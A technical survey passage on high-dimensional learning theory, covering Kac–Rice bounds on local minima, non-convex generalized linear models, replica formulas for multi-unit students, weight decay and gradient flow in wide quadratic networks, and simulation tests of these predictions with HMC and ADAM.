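*Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2025) uses the Kac–Rice formula, which expresses the expected number of local minima of a random function as an integral. The paper bounds this number for any loss that depends on the input through a fixed number of projections, including the loss of a two-layer network with k hidden units. For convex losses, such as that of multinomial regression, the bound is tight and proves earlier conjectures about the errors. The loss of a network with trained hidden units is not convex, and the bound need not be tight.

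### Non-convex losses with one unit

Without convexity, Gordon's theorem still gives the lower bound, but in general the true minimum can lie above it. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, identified conditions under which the two agree. They consider a student that minimises

Σ_μ ℓ(y_μ, w · x_μ/√d) + Σᵢ R(wᵢ),

where both the loss ℓ and the penalty R may be non-convex. The labels depend on the input only through the teacher's projection w⁰ · x/√d, and n and d grow at a fixed ratio. The theorem has four conditions.

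- The inputs are standard Gaussian.
- Either the length of w has an upper limit, or the loss and penalty grow at infinity, with R(w) at least a positive multiple of w².
- At the solution of the formula, two one-dimensional minimisation problems, one for a single weight and one for a single example, have minimisers that vary smoothly (more precisely, Lipschitz continuously) with their inputs.
- The solution passes the stability test, P < 1.

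Under these conditions, the minimum of the training objective, divided by the input dimension, converges to the value given by the replica-symmetric formula. The squared length of every global minimiser and its overlap with the teacher also converge to their predicted values if a slightly perturbed version of the formula is differentiable. These two numbers determine the test error.

The third condition limits how non-convex the loss can be. On each training example, the student's output z minimises (z − ω)²/(2V) + ℓ(y, z), where ω is the output on that example of a student trained without it, and the formula gives V. If the curvature of ℓ is never below −a and aV < 1, this expression is convex in z, and z moves at most 1/(1 − aV) times as fast as ω. Otherwise z may jump as ω changes, and the condition can fail.

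The proof obtains the matching upper bound by running AMP from a vector built from the teacher's weights to have exactly the predicted overlap and length. The stability condition makes successive iterates approach each other exponentially fast, and their training loss converges to Gordon's lower bound. The lower bound applies to all weight vectors, so it rules out the distant solutions that a local stability test would miss. A real student has no access to the teacher's weights, so the theorem locates the global minimum but does not show that an algorithm without those weights can find it.

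Vilucchio and colleagues take robust regression as their main example. When the labels contain outliers, they find that the non-convex Tukey loss, which levels off for large residuals, gives a lower error than the convex Huber loss and least squares, with the parameters of each loss tuned. Their predictions agree closely with simulations. For the theorem to apply, they had to add a small term that makes the Tukey loss grow again at infinity.

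Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, apply the Kac–Rice method to all local minima, not only the global one, of the same kind of one-unit problem with a smooth loss. They prove that all local minima have the same limiting overlap, length and errors when n/d exceeds an explicit constant that depends on the loss and the labels. Any algorithm that reaches a local minimum then has the predicted error. Earlier general results of this type needed n to be at least of order d log d.

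The explicit constant is not the exact threshold. Montanari and Saeed conjecture a smaller threshold from heuristic arguments and test it on Tukey regression with d = 200, running gradient descent from 30 random starting points on each of 30 data sets. Above the conjectured threshold, all 30 runs on a given data set ended at the same point, and below it they ended at very different points.

### Several units: a conjecture and a partial theorem

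For students with several trained units, Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, state the general prediction as a conjecture. The labels depend on k projections of a Gaussian input, the student uses k′ projections, and both numbers stay fixed as n and d grow at the ratio α₁. The student chooses a d × k′ matrix W with orthonormal columns to maximise

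(1/n) Σ_μ h(y_μ, Wᵀx_μ),

where h is minus the loss. This covers two-layer networks, because any set of hidden weight vectors is a combination of the columns of W, and optimising the combination and the readout weights involves only a fixed number of parameters.

The conjecture says that, for every bounded continuous h, the maximum converges to

**sup_R inf_{μ, M, C} F(μ, M, C, R).**

R is the matrix of overlaps between student and teacher, M is a path of k′ × k′ matrices, and C is a single such matrix. F is an explicit function that involves the solution of a partial differential equation. The key variable μ is a non-decreasing function on [0, 1) that describes how the overlaps between near-optimal students are distributed. It is zero under replica symmetry, a step function when there are finitely many steps of symmetry breaking, and continuously increasing under full breaking. The formula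 is the analogue of Parisi's formula for disordered magnets, and Montanari and Zhou derive it with the replica method.

What they prove about replica symmetry concerns k = k′ = 1. Let v(r) be the average of h on a new example for a student with overlap r. They assume that h is not flat at the teacher's own output, in the sense that E[(∂h)²] > 0, and that v is largest at r = 1 or r = −1, with a non-zero slope there. Then constants C and α₀ exist such that, for every α₁ > α₀,

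- the infimum in the formula is attained at μ = 0 for every r with 1 − r² ≤ C/α₁, and
- the optimal overlap r* satisfies 1 − r*² ≤ C/α₁.

This statement concerns the variational problem and does not by itself describe a trained student. A corollary shows that if the assumptions of Montanari and Saeed's theorem also hold, the conjecture for one unit is true at large enough α₁, and the student's overlap converges to r*. For two or more units, the general formula remains a conjecture.

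In the replica-symmetric case, the formula can be interpreted through the student's hidden input. Let G be the teacher's hidden input and Z an independent standard Gaussian number. On a new example, the student's hidden input is r*G + √(1 − r*²) Z. On a training example, it is r*G + √(1 − r*²)(Z + U), where U is chosen to minimise the average training loss, subject to its mean square being at most 1/α₁. Overfitting thus amounts to shifting the student's hidden input on each training example, with a limit on the mean square shift.

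The linear unit provides a check, although the conjecture as stated does not cover its squared loss, which is unbounded. For α₁ = 2, Δ = 0.5 and a student of the same length as the teacher, the formula gives r* = 0.843. The mean squared error, including noise, is 0.272 on the training examples and 0.814 on new ones. Ridge regression gives the same test error when its penalty is about 0.216, the value that makes Q = 1.

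Montanari and Zhou also analyse a polynomial-time version of AMP that has a second stage of many small steps and works even where replica symmetry breaks. They prove which training and test errors it reaches for any fixed k and k′. They expect, but do not prove, that no polynomial-time algorithm reaches a lower training loss. For one ReLU unit with weak signal, d = 100 and n/d = 200, projected gradient descent closely followed the prediction for this algorithm. Both had a clearly larger test error than Bayes-optimal AMP.

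### Weight decay in wide quadratic networks

Unlike most networks with trained hidden layers, wide networks with quadratic activation have a training problem that becomes convex after a change of variables. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) use this convexity in *The Nuclear Route* to find the error of a loss-minimising student at n ~ d². The teacher has k = γd units and the student has k′ = κd units, with κ ≥ 1. All readout weights are equal, and both networks subtract the mean of the quadratic activation.

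The student's output depends on its weights W only through the matrix S = WᵀW/√(k′d). The weight decay term does too, since

c‖W‖² = c√(k′d) · Tr S.

S has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace equals its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Statisticians use the nuclear norm as a convex substitute for the rank. Weight decay therefore favours matrices S of low rank, which a narrower network could also represent. When k′ ≥ d, every matrix without negative eigenvalues corresponds to some W, so minimising the loss over W is the same as solving a convex problem in S.

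The solution takes the form of matrix denoising with a simple rule. Let S⁰ be the teacher's matrix, with the same normalisation. Add Gaussian noise of variance τ to it, subtract a threshold t from every eigenvalue, and set negative results to zero. Let D be the mean squared error of this estimate of S⁰, and J the mean square of the new eigenvalues. The theorem of Erba and colleagues is then equivalent to two equations for τ and t,

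**4α₂τ = Δ + 2D, t (4α₂ − 2 ∂J/∂τ) = c√κ,**

and the student's squared error above the label noise is 2D. The Bayes-optimal student solves the same denoising problem with the optimal correction to each eigenvalue instead of a fixed threshold.

The theorem holds for every α₂, every γ, c > 0 and Δ ≥ 0, and for all global minimisers. The teacher may be random or fixed, as long as the eigenvalue distribution of S⁰ converges. The proof first replaces the matrices xxᵀ − I with Gaussian matrices, as in the proof for the Bayes-optimal student. It then constructs an AMP algorithm whose fixed point solves the convex problem, and tracks the algorithm with state evolution. The proof needs no unproved stability condition because the problem is convex in S.

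The error depends on the student's width only through c√κ, so a student with 10d units has the same error as one with d units if its weight decay is smaller by a factor √10. Earlier work had shown that every local minimum of the original loss is global when k′ ≥ d, so gradient descent reaches the predicted error if it converges to a minimum. In runs with d = 300 and γ = 0.2, the error of gradient descent agreed with the theorem even where the error was very small.

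The equations also give the price of weight decay compared with an optimal student. Take noiseless labels and let the weight decay tend to zero after d has gone to infinity. For γ ≤ 1, the student recovers S⁰ exactly once α₂ exceeds

γ − γ²/2 + min_s { ½(1 − γ)² φ(s) + ½γ(1 − γ)s² },

where φ(s) is the average of max(x − s, 0)² under the semicircle distribution on [−2, 2]. The part in front of the minimum is the threshold that Maillard and colleagues predicted for the Bayes-optimal student.

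| γ = k/d of the teacher | Bayes-optimal threshold | Threshold with vanishing weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.158 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The penalty is most harmful when the teacher is narrow. As γ tends to zero, the student needs three examples per teacher weight, while the optimal student needs one. With noisy labels, a weak penalty also makes the test error peak at the sample size where the network can no longer fit all the labels. Stronger weight decay smooths the peak.

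### Gradient flow in wide quadratic networks

The theorem on weight decay requires k′ ≥ d and does not describe the course of training. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for a student of any width proportional to d. They replace the network's measurement matrices with Gaussian matrices of the same covariance. They conjecture that the two models behave identically for large d, and their simulations support this.

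For the Gaussian model, Martin and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory to derive equations for the whole course of training. This method from physics replaces the interactions between many variables with a self-consistent noise and memory. The derivation is not a proof. The equations still contain large matrices, and Martin and colleagues doubt that the equations can be reduced to a few numbers.

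They argue that, with weight decay, the training dynamics simplify at long times to the Oja flow, which is gradient flow on a denoising problem. This step assumes that training settles into a steady state, but their convergence results for the Oja flow itself are rigorous. The resulting scalar equations give the final error and the singular values of the trained weights, and agree with several conclusions of Erba and colleagues.

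Martin and colleagues' new finding is that the behaviour of the overparameterised student persists below k′ = d, down to a smaller width that they calculate. Above that width, gradient flow reaches the global minimum over all matrices without negative eigenvalues, while below it training ends at a higher loss that depends on the width. They also study Langevin dynamics at vanishing temperature, whose stationary distribution concentrates on global minimisers, and obtain the same long-time equations as for gradient flow. This is evidence, again under simplifying assumptions, that gradient flow reaches the lowest loss possible for a network of its width.

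In the limit of small weight decay, the same equations give the sample size, as a function of both widths, at which the student recovers the teacher's matrix exactly. Without weight decay, the final state depends on the starting point, and the long-time equations no longer apply. Martin and colleagues only conjecture a recovery threshold for this case, and their simulations support it.

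## Simulations of wide networks

The formulas for wide networks with general activations rest on unproved steps, so most of the evidence for them comes from simulations. The group that proposed the formulas also tested them, each time comparing a student's error on new inputs with the prediction. Some tests check whether the predicted solutions exist, and others check whether an algorithm that does not know the teacher can find them.

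### Sampling students from the posterior

For Gaussian weights, the group uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle and gives it a random velocity. The gradient of the log-posterior acts as a force on the particle for a few steps, and the algorithm then accepts or rejects the new position. Weights of ±1 have no gradient, so for these the group uses Metropolis sampling, which proposes random changes and accepts each with a probability that depends on how it changes the posterior.

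Averaging over many sampled students is slow, since one sample takes about 100 seconds on a GPU in the experiments of *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*. Barbier and colleagues therefore usually draw one student per data set, measure its squared error above the noise on 10,000 to 100,000 new inputs, and halve it. This relies on the Gibbs error being twice the optimal error, both measured above the noise. They also averaged the outputs of s students, which should give (s + 1)/s times the optimal error above the noise, or 1.1 times for ten students, and the measured errors agreed.

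The chain's starting point matters a great deal. An *informed* start is at or near the teacher's weights, which a real student has no access to, while a random start does not use them.

### Chains that start at the teacher

The main comparisons with informed starts use these settings:

| Paper | d, k | Activation and weights | Readout weights | Δ | Data sets per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 150, 75 | ReLU and tanh(2x), Gaussian | equal or unequal | 0.1 | 10 |
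| May 2025 | 150, 75 | second and third Hermite polynomials and a mixture, ±1 | equal | 1.25 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 200, 100 | ReLU and tanh(2x), Gaussian | equal, four-valued or Gaussian | 0.1 | 12 |
| May 2026 | 200, 100 | tanh(2x), orthonormal | graded | 0.04 | 9 or 16 |

In all of them, the halved error of the sampled student lies close to the predicted curve.

The simulated overlaps also match the predictions. For ReLU units with Gaussian readouts, Barbier and colleagues grouped the hidden units by readout weight, averaged the student–teacher overlap in each group over 100 data sets, and recovered the predicted function Q(v). With four readout values, ±3/√5 and ±1/√5, the units with the larger readouts align first, at the sample size where the overlap R₂ of the quadratic parts jumps. For tanh(2x), the units with the smaller readouts align at α₂ = n/d² ≈ 5, which changes the error only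 slightly.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* reports an informed chain, started exactly at the teacher's weights, for a ReLU network with d = 200, k = 100, equal readouts and α₂ = 1. The overlaps R₃, R₄ and R₅ decay to zero, while R₂ settles at its predicted value. This is strong evidence for the universal phase, because starting at the teacher's weights favours overlaps that stay positive. At α₂ = 3 with Gaussian readouts, the same overlaps remain positive and match the predictions.

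The 2026 tests use readouts that decline gradually from unit to unit, either as a power law or exponentially, and one set of readouts spread evenly over a range. The measured overlaps follow the predicted profile unit by unit. However, Nguyen and Barbier initialise the k_c units that the theory counts as learnable with the teacher's weights and the others with random weights, so, as they point out, the simulations do not test k_c itself.

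Barbier and colleagues also checked the Gaussian hypothesis behind the formulas. They trained ReLU networks with d = 300 and k = 150 on 270,000 examples, sampling both layers by HMC. On 50,000 new inputs, the teacher's output had the predicted Gaussian distribution, and so did the part of the student's output that is uncorrelated with the teacher's. The joint moment generating function of the two outputs matched its Gaussian prediction with an average relative error of 1.5% over a grid of 441 points.

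### Random features and the extended GAMP-RIE

Two comparisons show how much the student gains by learning its hidden units. The first is with a random-feature student that has 3kd frozen hidden units. At d = 150 and k = 75, it has 33,750 trained readout weights, about three times as many as the teacher has parameters. Barbier and colleagues fitted it by ridge regression and chose the penalty by cross-validation. Its error is clearly larger than that of the informed HMC student.

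The second is GAMP-RIE, the matrix-sensing algorithm of Maillard and colleagues, which the group extended to general activations. The extended version estimates the linear part of the teacher by regression and subtracts it from the labels. It then runs the original algorithm on the result, treating the cubic and higher parts as extra label noise, as in the universal phase. The prediction on a new input is the sum of the estimated linear and quadratic parts.

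In the simulations, the error of GAMP-RIE follows the universal curve on both sides of the specialisation transition, for Gaussian and ±1 weights. GAMP-RIE outperforms kernel methods because it uses the eigenvalue distribution of the matrix S, whereas a kernel shrinks all entries of S alike. According to the denoising formula, for k = d/2 and a strong signal, the optimal denoiser's error on S is 1 − (1 − γ)² = 75% of the error of uniform shrinkage.

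### Can an algorithm find the specialised solution?

Unlike GAMP-RIE, sampling and gradient methods could in principle specialise. For ±1 weights and equal readouts, Metropolis chains reached the specialised solution only from informed starts. From random starts they got stuck, and over a range of sample sizes they had a larger error than GAMP-RIE.

With Gaussian weights, the results depend on the teacher. At d = 150 with equal readouts, random HMC chains stayed on the universal curve for ReLU units, but for tanh(2x) they reached the same specialised error as informed chains. At larger d, the random chains slow down even for tanh(2x). Barbier and colleagues found that the error drops quickly to the universal value, plateaus there, and approaches the specialised value only much later. The plateau lengthens as d grows.

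The group also trained students with ADAM, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size of each weight. For ReLU units and equal readouts, half of ADAM's error was close to the universal curve, so ADAM performed about as well as one student sampled from the universal phase. These figures are slightly optimistic because each is the lowest test error reached during training.

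The May 2025 paper measured how training time grows with d, using ReLU teachers with k = d/2, Δ = 10⁻⁴ and α₂ = 5. That is ten examples per weight, far above the predicted transition (α₂ = 0.22 for equal readouts). The universal error above the noise is 0.0122, and the optimal error is about a thousand times smaller. For each d, the group counted the ADAM updates until the test error fell below a threshold between 0.008 and 0.012, using the best batch size. They ran a similar test with HMC, using a mixture of the second and third Hermite polynomials at α₂ = 1 and a threshold on R₂. They then fitted an exponential and a power law in d to the times. The table gives the range of each fit's χ² over three thresholds, and smaller values mean better agreement.

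| Readouts | ADAM, exponential | ADAM, power law | HMC, exponential | HMC, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 5.6–21.1 | 26.5–61.1 | 1.1–2.2 | 6.4–8.0 |
| ±1 | 4.5–12.7 | 12.0–17.4 | 1.7–2.1 | 7.7–8.6 |
| uniform | 1.4–5.1 | 3.8–8.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gaussian | 0.8–3.0 | 0.6–2.3 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4–0.6 |

For equal and ±1 readouts, the exponential fits better at every threshold, which suggests that specialisation is hard for these algorithms. For Gaussian readouts, neither fit is consistently better, and the group calls the evidence inconclusive. Gaussian readouts may be easier because a few strong units specialise early, which reduces the effective noise for the rest. Even for equal readouts, the evidence covers only two algorithms. The May 2025 paper leaves open whether any polynomial-time method can beat GAMP-RIE on these teachers.

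### ADAM students narrower than the teacher

Nguyen and Barbier trained ADAM students of different widths on a tanh(2x) teacher with d = 200, k = 100 and Δ = 0.01. The teacher's i-th unit contributed a share of the output variance proportional to i^(−2β), with β = 1. Training lasted 10,000 epochs, and each result is an average over nine runs. The students also learned their readouts, because students with readouts fixed to the teacher's values were more likely to get stuck in local minima.

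At two examples per weight, a student narrower than the teacher outperforms one of the same width. Solving the fixed-point equations gives about 20 learnable units out of 100, and a student with many more than 20 units fits directions that the data do not determine. Below the best width, a student with k_s units learns roughly the k_s strongest teacher units, and the missing units dominate its error, which decays as k_s^(1−2β), or as 1/k_s for β = 1.

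The error also decays with the number of examples n at the predicted Bayes-optimal exponents when the student's width is close to k_c or is the best width on a grid. For β = 1 these exponents are −1/2 while the student is still learning units and −1 afterwards. Runs with β = 1.2 agreed similarly well with the exponents −7/12 and −1. At large n the decay is slower than predicted because ADAM fails to learn roughly the weakest 5% of the units. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether this failure is due to a computational barrier or to their training settings. All these runs use the same d and k, so they test how the error depends on n and on the student's width, but not on d.

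### Limits of informed starts

A chain that starts at the teacher can settle in a solution with only a tiny fraction of the posterior probability. Its error is then lower than that of the Bayes-optimal student because its starting point contains information that the data do not provide. In the earlier example with the third Hermite polynomial, at 1.25 examples per weight, such a chain would have an error of 0.42 for large d, although the predicted optimal error is 1.

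Barbier and colleagues note that in their own simulations, informed chains follow the specialised solution even at sample sizes where another solution has higher free entropy according to the formula. They also found that the Nishimori identity holds for chains that have settled in a non-dominant solution, so checking it does not reveal the problem. Agreement between informed chains and the theory therefore confirms that the solution exists and has the predicted error and overlaps, but the location of the transition still depends on the formula's comparison of free entropies. The evidence is stronger where chains from both starts reach the same solution, as for tanh(2x) with equal readouts at d = 150, or where an informed chain loses its initial alignment with the teacher.

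The same bias affects one of the group's arguments against its January 2025 theory. The May 2025 paper notes that that theory places the transition at a larger sample size than the simulations do. But informed chains can leave the universal curve before the specialised solution becomes dominant, which tends to make the transition look early. The measured overlaps are better evidence, and they agree much more closely with the newer formula.

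### Finite size and reported disagreements

The formulas describe infinitely large networks, whereas most of the simulations have d between 100 and 200. The neglected contribution of unaligned units to R₃ is up to 0.04 at d = 150. Halving it at fixed k/d and α₂ would require d = 600, and computing the gradient on the whole data set would then take 256 times as long, since the time grows like nkd ~ d⁴. Barbier and colleagues reduced another finite-size effect by fixing the readouts at evenly spaced quantiles of their distribution instead of drawing them at random.

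The simulations disagree most directly with the theory on R₂. In the HMC runs at α₂ = 1, the chains that escaped the plateau settled about 1% away from the predicted value. For ±1 readouts the prediction is 0.948 and perfect learning corresponds to 1, so a 1% shift changes the remaining error on the quadratic part by almost a fifth. The group does not know whether the cause is the finite size or an effect missing from the theory.

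The other disagreement, already noted, is for purely quadratic activation, where the formula's free entropy can differ by up to about 1% from the value that Xu and colleagues proved. Error curves averaged over 10 to 16 data sets at d = 150 would probably not reveal a discrepancy this small, so good agreement cannot show whether the formula is exact or only a close approximation.
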